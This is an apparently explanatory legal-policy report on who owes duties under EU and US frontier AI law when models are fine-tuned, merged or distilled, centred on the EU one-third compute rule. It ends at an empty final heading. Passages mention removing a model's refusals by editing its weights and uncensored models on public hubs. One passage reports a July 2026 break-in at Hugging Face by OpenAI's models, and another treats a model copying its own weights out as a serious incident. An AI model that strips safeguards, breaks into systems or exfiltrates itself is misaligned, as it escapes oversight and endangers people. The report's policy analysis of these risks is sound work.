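# Who owes frontier AI duties when a model is modified: original developers, fine-tuners and open-weight releases

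## The people who train and modify AI models, and the duties at stake

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, among them the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2024 the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that put duties on the organisations behind such models, such as testing them and reporting serious accidents. The legislators mostly had in mind companies that train a model from scratch and sell access to it. But many people take a model that somebody else trained, change it and pass it on. The law then has to settle when the person who changed the model takes on duties, which ones, and what the organisation that trained it still owes.

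### Training, weights and safeguards

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out random. To train the model, the developer collects text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token and measures the error. The program then works backwards through the function to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This process is repeated over trillions of tokens.

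After this pre-training, the developer spends a shorter stage training the model on examples of good answers and grading its attempts at tasks. The model also learns at this stage to refuse requests such as one for help with a chemical weapon. This refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so anyone who can train the weights further can also train the refusal away. Developers usually add filters and account monitoring around the model, but these protect only the copies that run on the developer's own computers.

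### Counting training compute

Laws measure the size of a training run in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the steps above. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and tracing the error back to the weights takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, published in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In many newer models only a fraction of the weights works on any one token, and N then counts only that fraction.

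A second way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a summary of draft guidelines from the European Commission's AI Office, lists both methods. Sixteen thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would take about 69 days to train a model of Llama's size.

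Three thresholds recur in the laws. Under the EU AI Act, a model that generates language, images or video counts, as a rule of thumb, as a general-purpose AI model above 10^23 FLOP. The AI Office had proposed 10^22 in April 2025 and raised the figure tenfold in its final guidelines that July. Above 10^25 FLOP, a model is legally presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, though the company may try to rebut the presumption. In April 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu reported that 11 companies worldwide had models above that threshold. The American threshold is 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used it, California's vetoed bill SB 1047 adopted it, and the frontier laws of California and New York still use it.

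Legislators like the measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. It also tracks how much money developers have. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) call the original developers a sensible place to start in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, because they generally have the resources to take effective measures. The measure tracks danger much less closely, which is presumably why the EU made its presumption rebuttable.

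When a firm trains all the weights of an existing model further, N is the same in the formula for both training runs and cancels out, so the firm's compute as a share of the original is the ratio of the two token counts. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 150 million tokens, roughly a thousand books, takes about 0.001% of the compute Meta used to train the model.

### From the original developer to the user

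The original developer trains the model. It may keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, or publish them, as Alibaba has done with hundreds of models in its Qwen family. Published weights are usually stored by a model host. The best known is Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload and download models. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had 18 million individual users in September, when Nvidia announced a $13 billion deal to buy the company. A modifier changes the model. An application builder puts the original or modified model into a product, such as a chatbot or a records system, and the user works with that product.

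One company can have several of these roles. A modifier does not need to hold the weights. Some developers of closed models offer fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads data and the weights stay on the developer's servers. Under the AI Act, a model's "provider" is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" is a professional user.

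Williams and colleagues point out that modifiers exist because original developers are unlikely to have the staff or sector knowledge to adapt one model to medicine, law and engineering. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage the major models for others to use. According to Hugging Face's spring 2026 *State of Open Source*, independent developers accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. Large companies also modify models. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) that most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

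### Ways of changing a model

Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, arrange the techniques on a scale from light to heavy. Those at the light end leave the model's weights unchanged. A company may write careful instructions for the model (prompting) or adjust a setting such as "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. It may also connect the model to the company's documents, so that the system fetches relevant passages before answering (retrieval-augmented generation).

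Fine-tuning changes the weights. In full fine-tuning the modifier continues the training on new examples and lets every weight move. Adapters are cheaper. In the commonest method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the modifier freezes each large table of weights W and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + B × A

B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 16,384 rows and columns, it holds 268 million numbers, while B and A at a width of 16 together hold about half a million, or 0.2% as many. Compute falls by far less, because every training token still has to pass through the whole model. Modifiers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or another program score the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

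Merging, which is missing from Hacker and Holweg's scale, combines the weights of two or more related models, in the simplest case by averaging them. It changes the weights without training, so it uses almost no training compute. One popular way of removing refusals also uses almost no training compute. It locates the internal pattern that accompanies refusals and edits it out of the weights. Compression, or quantization, rounds the weights so that the model fits on smaller machines.

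Distillation is among the most extensive kinds of modification. The modifier trains a second, usually smaller model to imitate the first model's answers. This leaves the original weights unchanged and produces a new set of weights with some of the first model's abilities.

The scale ranks techniques by how deeply they change the model, which is a poor guide to how much harm they can do. In one of Hacker and Holweg's own examples, a maintenance assistant endangers workers because its document store holds outdated manuals, even though nobody has changed its weights.

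### How many modified models there are

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, including both originals and modifications. The modified ones are harder to count. Constellation Research, quoting the platform's August report, gives 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times the figure for Meta, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Those three families total about 290,000 derivatives, a reasonable minimum for the whole platform. Qwen gained about 180 to 210 derivatives a day. By December its total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the autumn report.

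*Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported that Alibaba itself counts more than 300,000 derivatives. The counts probably differ because of how derivatives are defined. In March, Hugging Face had 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, but over 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen.

Most models on Hugging Face are hardly used. According to figures from the August report, cited by 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. A regulator that looked only at the most downloaded models would still have about 44,000 to examine. Some popular models are also worrying. Of the 30 models on the first page of the site's trending list in late October, four were labelled as having had their safeguards removed, and one of those showed 2.18 million downloads. Another of the four was a version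 of a DeepSeek model, and the original model's page had last changed only eleven days before.

### The duties

The table lists the main duties in frontier AI laws. "California" means SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier law, which applies its heavier duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Duty | What it requires | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Keep a current technical description of the model for regulators and for firms that build on it | EU: providers of general-purpose models, with relief for some open-source releases |
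| Copyright policy | Adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law | EU: all providers of general-purpose models |
| Risk assessment | Test the model, including by attacking it, and assess severe risks | EU: providers of systemic-risk models; California: large developers |
| Security | Protect the model and its weights against theft and tampering | EU: providers of systemic-risk models; California: large developers, through their frameworks |
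| Incident reports | Report serious incidents to the authorities | EU: providers of systemic-risk models; California: all frontier developers |
| Published safety framework | Publish, and follow, a plan for managing catastrophic risk | California: large developers |

Several of these duties require knowledge that only one party has. A modifier cannot describe training data it has never seen, and an original developer that has published its weights may never hear of an accident that happens after the model has passed through several other parties. Williams and colleagues likewise argue that modifiers may lack the access and information they need to find the risks they have created, and that original developers are unlikely to foresee every modification.

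### A hospital assistant

In a hypothetical case, an American company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights. A French supplier of hospital software fine-tunes it on 150 million tokens of discharge letters and drug guidelines, and trains it to refer questions about an individual patient's dose to a pharmacist. The supplier posts the model on a public hub so that hospitals can run it on their own machines. An anonymous user removes the model's refusals, including the one about doses, and uploads an "uncensored" version. A start-up builds a health chatbot on that version. A man with kidney disease asks the chatbot how much of a painkiller he can take, follows the answer and ends up in intensive care.

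Most of this story is plausible. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, so the supplier would be starting with a near-frontier model. Everyone in the chain also has a defence. The American company's model would have declined the question, and the supplier's model would have referred it to a pharmacist. The anonymous user used almost no computation and sold nothing, the host only stored files, and the start-up never changed the model's weights.

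Hacker and Holweg treat a modified model's output as the joint product of the original developer and whoever customised the model. To trace a fault, they propose keeping a copy of the base model and asking it the same question. If the base model behaves well, the fault probably lies with a later change. The test would work here, but nobody can find the person it would implicate. It is also less helpful for deciding whether the American company, which could have guessed that stripped copies would appear, should have done more before it published the weights.

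The case raises two legal questions, which Hacker and Holweg rightly keep apart. The first is who owes duties to the regulator. An authority can enforce these duties before anything goes wrong, even if nobody is ever hurt. The American company has them because its model is over the EU's threshold. The supplier very likely does not have them for the model, because the EU's indicative threshold for modifiers is a third of the original model's training compute and the supplier used about a hundred-thousandth. It may still have duties under other parts of the AI Act because of the medical product it sells.

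Product liability and negligence law determine who must compensate the man in intensive care. Courts look at defects, carelessness and causes, and no FLOP threshold decides the case. A company can therefore owe the patient damages even if it has no duties to the AI Office, and it can be sued even if it has met every duty in the table. The patient's lawyers will want a defendant they can identify and who can pay, which rules out the anonymous user and makes the start-up, the supplier and the American company the likely targets.

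## The EU test for when a modifier becomes a provider

The French supplier in the hospital example does not have the duties of a model provider because it used so little compute. This test comes from guidance, since the AI Act contains none. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, mentions that general-purpose AI models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but no article specifies how much modification that takes. The closest provision is Article 25, which makes anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, such as a recruitment tool, that system's provider, but it does not cover the models inside such systems.

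Hacker and Holweg reject reading this silence as freeing modifiers of models from any provider duties, though they concede that the reading is possible. In their example, someone fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech and offers the result as a chatbot. The original developer did not do the fine-tuning and may never hear of it, so if the modifier owed nothing either, nobody would have to assess the new model's risks.

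### The standard, the one-third rule and the fallback

The current test is in section 3.2 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, two weeks before the model duties began to apply. The Commission treats a modifier as the provider of the new version only when the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Generality is roughly the range of tasks a model can do, and capabilities are how well it does them. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. A significant change in any one of the three is enough. Removing a model's refusals, for example, makes it no more general and hardly more capable, but may well raise the systemic risk.

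The Commission took the idea from its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules. Under the guide, a product may count as new after important changes or overhauls meant to modify its original performance, purpose or type.

A firm that has just fine-tuned a model cannot readily tell whether the change is significant in this sense, so the Commission adds an indicative criterion:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

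If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses the relevant legal threshold instead. The cutoff is then a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is any other general-purpose model.

It is unclear how strictly the "indicative" criterion applies. On the separate question of whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission says that a model above 10^23 FLOP may exceptionally fall outside the category and a model below it may exceptionally fall inside. Section 3.2 has no matching sentence for modifiers, though the guidelines say elsewhere that each case needs its own assessment. The European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines is more favourable to modifiers, saying that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically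 when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A modifier who makes a dangerous change with little compute therefore seems to meet the legal standard for becoming a provider but not the compute criterion, and the FAQ suggests that this modifier would not become a provider.

### Why a third, and why a third of the original

In April 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had proposed something different. Its draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), set fixed lines for modifiers at a third of the legal thresholds: about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the ordinary duties and 3 × 10^24 for the systemic-risk duties. (Hacker and Holweg describe the draft as if it already used a third of the original model's own compute, and so does a law firm's comparison of the two texts, Orrick's *Guidelines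 on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). That came only in July.)

The European Commission defends the relative threshold as equal treatment. Compute grows with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data, so fine-tuning on the same documents takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A firm modifying a large model would therefore reach a fixed threshold before a firm making the same modification to a small one. The Commission adds that the lower threshold for small models should not discourage anyone from modifying them, since modifying them also takes less compute.

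This argument supports a threshold that rises with the number of weights, but the Commission's threshold also rises with the amount of original training data. Suppose two models have 70 billion weights each, but one was trained on 2 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion. A modifier who trains all the weights crosses the threshold at about 0.67 trillion tokens on the first model and 5 trillion on the second, even though training on a given data set takes the same compute for both. The rule may still be sensible if a model trained on more data is harder to change, but the Commission does not argue that. A later section addresses the empirical question of whether compute predicts change at all.

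The Commission explains the one-third threshold by saying that it expects a model modified with this much compute to change significantly, and it gives a reason for each group of duties. Regulators and firms that build on the model may need to know about its new properties. So much training will also have used a lot of data, which matters for copyright. If the original was a systemic-risk model, its developer could not reasonably have foreseen the change in risk. These are good reasons to have a threshold, but they would support a tenth or a half about as well as a third.

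The Commission chose to rely on a proxy for how much a model has changed instead of measuring the change directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses both approaches. Direct measurement compares the model's capability profile, or its answers to individual questions, before and after the modification. Proxies include the compute and data used to make the modification. According to the European Commission (2025), the series that includes this study informed its guidelines. In the April draft, the AI Office had already called benchmarks too immature to determine whether a model is general-purpose, and had wanted a criterion that firms could easily check for themselves.

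### The developer's own later training, and fine-tuning through an API

As Orrick stresses, the one-third rule in the final guidelines applies only to downstream actors. In section 2.2, the European Commission says that a model's life starts with the large pre-training run. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, or has someone else do on its behalf, is part of the same model, even after release. Under the April draft, a developer's own further training could have produced a distinct model if it used more than the fixed amounts that applied to modifiers.

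If the developer of a model trained on 15 trillion tokens trains it on 6 trillion more, it is still the same model, but an outside firm that does the same becomes the provider of a new one. This makes sense for systemic-risk models, because the original developer must keep assessing the risks throughout the model's life, including after retraining. But it also affects who gets extra time to comply. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, and this grace period covers their whole lifecycle, so a developer can keep improving an old model without losing it. An outside firm that modifies the model enough to become a provider presumably gets no grace period, because its model is new.

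It can be unclear whether the original provider or a downstream actor has modified a model. When a developer sells fine-tuning through an API (a programming interface over the internet), the customer supplies the examples but never holds the weights. The Commission writes in a footnote to section 3.2 that the answer depends on the case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor.

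If the test is who controls the weights, the developer is the one who modified the model, the fine-tuned version is part of the original, and the customer cannot become a provider however much compute it pays for. That would suit regulators, since the developer can inspect the training data and switch the model off. But the Act also counts as a provider someone who has others develop a model, and a customer who orders a heavily fine-tuned version and sells it under its own brand closely resembles that. The footnote could support either result. The answer is much easier for open weights, because a firm that downloads the weights and trains them on rented machines controls its own copy.

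### Legal force, and whether the text has changed

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the European Commission has exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and it has announced that it will base enforcement on the guidelines. A modifier well below the threshold therefore runs little risk of a fine today, though the Court might disagree with the Commission if, say, a competitor or an injured customer raised the point in a lawsuit.

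The Commission promised to review the text whenever experience, technology or the market required it, and kept the option of withdrawing it. No revised version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Commission's FAQ still gives the one-third rule, and *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a legal analysis from April 2026, treats it as current. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August.

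### What counts as compute

The annex to the guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For a systemic-risk model, and for determining whether a model is one, the European Commission asks for the cumulative amount, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

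The biggest practical difference is synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training. Under the cumulative count, a developer must count the compute spent generating such data, including any output it discards, unless the data are publicly accessible. Suppose a modifier has Llama 3.1 405B write 10 billion tokens of exercises, then fine-tunes the same model on the best 1 billion. The fine-tuning takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Writing the exercises takes about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, since generating a token needs only the two operations per weight of a forward pass. The total is more than four times the fine-tuning alone. If the modifier publishes the exercises, it may leave out the compute spent writing them.

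Several other items stay outside the cumulative count:

- tests and evaluations that only diagnose the model
- research whose only benefit is what the staff learned from it
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning
- the training of a parent model used for distillation

The last exclusion is generous because it may keep a student model below the systemic-risk threshold even when the student has much of its parent's ability. If a student took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and learned from the private answers of a parent that took 4 × 10^25, the developer counts the compute for training the student and producing the parent's answers, but none of the 4 × 10^25. Hacker and Holweg would presume that a model distilled from one above a threshold has inherited the capabilities that the threshold stands for, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

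Anyone who merges the weights of existing models must add those models' training compute to the cumulative total. It is unclear how this affects the one-third rule. The merge itself appears to use almost no training compute. But if the second model's training counted as part of the modification, many merges between models of similar size would exceed the one-third threshold, and hobbyists would become providers by averaging two models' weights. This is very unlikely to be the intention, but the text does not rule it out.

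It is similarly unclear how much of the compute used in reinforcement learning counts. Much of it is used to generate attempts at tasks, before a training step changes the weights. These attempts look like private synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them would count towards the cumulative total for a systemic-risk model. For an ordinary model, it depends on whether the attempts are judged to contribute "directly" to the updates.

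Providers may use any estimation method, including chip records or the formula from the previous section, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so training at lower precision does not reduce the total. The margin matters more for a ratio than for a single figure, because both estimates can be off. If a modifier reports exactly one third, with errors of up to 30% in each estimate, the true share could be between 18% and 62%.

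### The numbers for a 70-billion-parameter model

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the model is a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk threshold. Each further token of full fine-tuning takes 6 × 70 billion = 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP, which gives the following amounts.

| | Tokens | FLOP | Share of original compute |
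|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 100% |
| A fine-tuning run | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | 0.007% |
| Line in the April 2025 draft | about 7 billion | 3 × 10^21 | 0.05% |
| Line if the original compute is unknown | about 79 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 | 0.5% |
| One-third line | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 33% |

The fine-tuning run on 1 billion tokens, already large for a specialist firm, uses 1/15,000 of the original compute. It would take about a day and a half on a machine with eight of the chips from the earlier example, which reach 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations a second. To cross the one-third threshold, a modifier would have to run a thousand such chips for two months and find more than 5 trillion tokens worth training on.

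A modifier who trains an adapter can use more data before reaching the threshold. The original weights stay frozen, so training skips the step that calculates how to change each of them. This saves about a third of the computation, so the modifier could train on some 7.5 trillion tokens before crossing the threshold.

The move from a fixed to a relative threshold was therefore a large concession, raising the limit for this model about 700-fold, from 7 billion tokens to 5 trillion. A specialist firm with a decent budget could reach the April threshold, but most firms that can reach the July threshold could also train a model of their own.

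### Hard cases

The cases below are hypothetical. The Commission has not ruled on any of them, and the answers are inferences from the guidelines and the Act.

#### The original compute is a secret

If a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and a modifier uses another 10^25 FLOP, whether the modifier becomes a provider depends on what the developer chose to disclose. A modifier that knows the original figure has a threshold of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and is well below it. For a modifier that neither knows the figure nor can estimate it, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the same modification uses about three times that amount.

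The lower limit that applies when the original model's training compute is unknown at least gives modifiers a reason to ask for the figure. But a developer that keeps it secret loses nothing, and the modifier bears the consequences. The effect is even larger for the 70-billion-weight model above, where the limit falls by a factor of 63. The limit also jumps strangely at the systemic-risk threshold. If neither figure is known, a modifier of a model just below 10^25 FLOP may use 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP without becoming a provider, while a modifier of a model just above it may use a hundred times as much, although the law treats the model above the threshold as more dangerous.

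In practice the fallback should rarely apply to open models. Anyone can count the weights in a published file, and many developers announce how many tokens they trained on, so the original training compute can usually be estimated. The fallback could matter more for closed models, but their customers mostly fine-tune through an API, and it is doubtful that this makes them modifiers.

#### Two modifiers in a row

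Suppose one firm trains a model further, using 30% of the original compute, and publishes the result. A second, unconnected firm then adds another 30%. Neither firm crosses the threshold. The second firm stays below it whether its share is measured against the original developer's model (30%) or the version it downloaded (23%). The final model has had 60% more training than the original, but nobody is its provider, and more firms could continue in the same way.

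The case is far-fetched for a large model, since 30% of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP corresponds to training on 4.5 trillion tokens, but it is quite realistic for a small one. The annex lists a model with 600 million weights that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, just enough to count as general-purpose. Thirty per cent of that would take about 27,000 hours on one of the chips above, or five weeks on 32 of them. If the two firms were working together, the Commission could presumably treat them as one. If they were unconnected, it would have to fall back on the legal standard, and even that applies to the change each modification makes, not to their combined effect.

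#### A model that passes 10^25 in other hands

A developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold, and another firm modifies it using a further 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over the threshold, so the Act presumes that the modified model has the capabilities that bring systemic risk. Yet the second firm added only 22% of the original compute, so the one-third rule does not make it a provider. The original developer is responsible for its own model, which is below the threshold.

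The AI Office had anticipated this problem in the European Commission's April draft. Under that draft, a modifier would have owed the systemic-risk duties if the original model's training compute was below 10^25 FLOP, the original and modification compute together exceeded that threshold, and the modifier knew or should have known the original amount. Otherwise, nobody would have assessed the systemic risks, because the original developer had no duty to. In a December 2025 article, Hacker and Holweg praised the condition for stopping companies from escaping the duties by splitting development between several actors. But the Commission had dropped it five months earlier, in final guidelines that do not explain why.

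The Commission could still treat the second firm as a provider under the legal standard. When a modification moves a model into the category that the Act presumes to pose systemic risk, it is hard to argue that the model's systemic risk has not changed significantly. The annex also supports this reading, because it says that anyone who starts from existing weights should include the compute used to produce them in the cumulative total. This is probably the better reading, but it means that a firm that followed the published number in good faith would be a provider with the heaviest set of duties, contrary to the FAQ.

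#### A model that stays in-house

A company that modifies a model can become a provider even if it only uses the model internally. A provider has to place the model on the market, which the Act defines in terms of supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. Section 3.1.2 of the European Commission's guidelines counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for a product or service to third parties, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A bank that retrains a model past the one-third compute threshold and runs it only on its own servers is therefore a provider if it screens loan applications with the model, but probably not if it only searches its own meeting minutes.

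Recital 97 exempts purely internal uses like the search of the minutes, but it adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties because of their potential for harm. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. It starts from a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. According to OpenAI, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. A recital can guide the reading of an article but cannot replace one, so a company with an in-house model would still have an argument in court that the model is out of scope.

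#### A developer that excludes the EU

A firm can also become a provider without crossing any compute threshold. Suppose a developer outside the EU clearly and unequivocally excludes its model from distribution and use on the EU market. If another firm nevertheless builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU, the Commission regards that firm as the model's provider. The firm would then owe a provider's duties even if it had only fine-tuned the model on a few thousand documents or had not changed it at all.

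### Criticism of the loopholes and the Commission's answer

*The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (Veale and Quintais, 2025) finds that the rules leave loopholes for companies that want to avoid regulation, including fine-tuning along the value chain, non-commercial models and open-source models. The paper does not cover the systemic-risk rules, so the gap at 10^25 is in addition to these loopholes. The non-commercial loophole matters for modifiers too. The anonymous user who uploaded the uncensored hospital model may not have acted "in the course of a commercial activity", and in that case would not be a provider even after using half of the original compute. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces part of the uncertainty to the lack of a clear legal boundary between a model and the system around it, which can make it unclear which of the two somebody has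 modified.

Hacker and Holweg accept the one-third rule as a clear baseline but think it is not enough on its own, because fine-tuning that uses little compute can make a model much more dangerous, and changes to system prompts, filters or document stores are unrelated to training compute. They would keep the threshold and add a short assessment of consequences, which could make a modifier a provider even below it.

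The Commission concedes in its guidelines that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". It expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute, and says its approach may change with the technology and the market. In the April draft, the AI Office went further and assumed that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly. In its FAQ, the Commission says it deliberately set the threshold high to support innovation, so that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden.

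This is a fair answer to the complaint that the rule covers hardly anyone today, provided the AI Office's assumption about risk was right. It does not address the successive modifiers or the model that passes 10^25 after leaving its original developer, because those gaps come from how the rule adds up compute and will remain however much compute modifiers use. The forward-looking argument was also stronger in April than it is now. Larger fine-tuning budgets would in time have brought more modifiers above fixed thresholds, but with a relative threshold they will do so only if they grow faster than the budgets of the companies that train the original models.

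## What an EU modifier takes on and what stays with the original provider

Suppose a firm trains the 70-billion-weight model from the previous section on 6 trillion more tokens. This uses 40% of the original compute, so the firm becomes the provider of the modified version. The original developer is still the provider of the version it released, so each company is responsible for its own model.

### The duties for an ordinary model

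Under recital 109 of the AI Act, the obligations of someone who modifies or fine-tunes a model "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning". The European Commission applies this limit to each duty separately in its guidelines.

| Duty | Who it serves | What the modifier has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | The modification |
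| Information on capabilities and limitations | Firms that build the model into AI systems | The modification |
| Copyright policy | Owners of the training material | The data used in the modification |
| Summary of training content | The public | The data used in the modification |
| Authorised representative in the EU, for firms based elsewhere | The authorities | No reduction |

The firm in the example would describe how it trained on its 6 trillion tokens, where they came from and how the model performed in tests. It would need a policy for respecting the opt-outs copyright owners had attached to that material. It would not have to account for the first 15 trillion tokens, which it has probably never seen.

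Recital 109 also exempts people who develop or use models for non-professional or research purposes, and calls for simpler compliance for small firms (the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 109* page). *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), an article by compliance professionals, describes the duties as manageable because companies mostly need the same records for other reasons. The duties do seem manageable for a firm that can afford to run a thousand chips for two months.

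The legal basis for the limit is weaker than the table suggests. The current wording on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires documentation "of the model" and makes no exception for modifiers. The limit therefore rests on a recital and on guidelines that the Commission can withdraw.

A bigger difficulty is that the limit works much better for describing data than behaviour. One company can describe its 15 trillion tokens and the other its 6 trillion, but a customer building on the modified model needs to know what the whole model can do. The extra training may have improved its French and damaged its arithmetic, and nobody can work that out from the original documentation plus a list of changes. The modifier has to test the complete model even if it only writes up the differences. For an ordinary model this means a few more days of testing, but for a systemic-risk model it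 affects what the modifier is responsible for.

### The duties for a systemic-risk model

The American company's model in the hospital example took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a modifier who uses more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a provider. The European Commission then presumes that the modified model also has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches the most advanced models, and treats it as a systemic-risk model. This presumption changes little for most models, because the modifier's cumulative total must include the original compute, which is already over 10^25 FLOP. It matters more for models that the Commission has designated as systemic-risk despite lower compute.

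The modifier must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after it knows that it will cross the threshold. Companies book this much computing power in advance, and the Commission expects them to estimate their compute before a large run begins. A modifier that has reserved the chips may therefore have to notify before training starts. It must give its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate.

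The modifier can use the same notification to argue that its model does not belong in the category. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time, so the standard rises as those models improve. Someone who retrains a 2024 model in late 2026 might have a good case if the result is still far behind the leading models. But the modifier has to prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The modifier cannot rely on safeguards it has added, because in the Commission's view a model with mitigations still poses the risks that the mitigations address.

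Article 55 then adds the systemic-risk duties: testing the model, assessing and reducing its risks throughout its life, reporting serious incidents, and securing the model and its hardware. According to the guidelines, serious incidents include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems.

### Whether a risk assessment can stop at the modification

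The European Commission evidently thinks a modifier of a systemic-risk model must assess more than the risks its own training added. It limits modifiers' documentation, copyright and training-summary duties to the modification, but mentions no such limit when it requires modifiers of systemic-risk models to comply with Article 55. A modifier could argue that the limit still applies, because Recital 109 applies it to the obligations of general-purpose model providers without distinction, and a systemic-risk model is a general-purpose model.

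In substance the Commission has the better argument, because a model's risks can't be separated into those from the original training data and those from the added data. For example, the original model might know a great deal of virology but refuse to help with dangerous experiments. A modifier might then train it so heavily on software engineering that the refusals weaken. An assessment of the added data would miss the problem because none of that data concerns viruses, and the original developer's assessment would miss it because the refusals in its own version still work. Only someone who tests the modified model as a whole would notice. Assessing the whole model also fits the Commission's reason for putting these duties on modifiers, which is that the original provider could not have foreseen the change in risk.

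The recital can still sensibly limit the modifier's work. The modifier could run the same tests on both versions of the model, concentrate on the areas where the results differ, and reuse the original developer's findings for the rest. To do this, it needs the original developer's test results in some detail. It would remain responsible for the whole model.

### What the modifier can demand from the original provider

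A modifier has only a weak right to the original developer's documentation. Article 53 entitles two groups to information. The authorities can request the full technical documentation, and firms that intend to build the model into an AI system receive enough to understand its capabilities and limitations, subject to the developer's trade secrets. A modifier that plans to sell its own chatbot belongs to the second group, but one that only retrains the model and passes on the weights belongs to neither and must rely on public information. Article 53 doesn't entitle either modifier to the original developer's systemic-risk assessment, which is probably the document they would most like to see.

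A firm that builds a model into a system can complain to the AI Office if the model's provider breaks the rules, and Mätzler reports that the office has opened a reporting channel for such firms. Getting documents from a large supplier can still be hard. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sold chatbots based on GPT-4 and struggled to get the required documentation from OpenAI. The company did not need the documentation for its own compliance because it had changed only the prompts and the document search.

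The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not oblige modifiers to tell the original provider anything, even when that provider remains responsible. Orrick advises requiring prompt reports of fine-tuning, audit rights and adequate documentation by contract, which is good advice for a developer that knows its customers.

### Modifiers below the threshold

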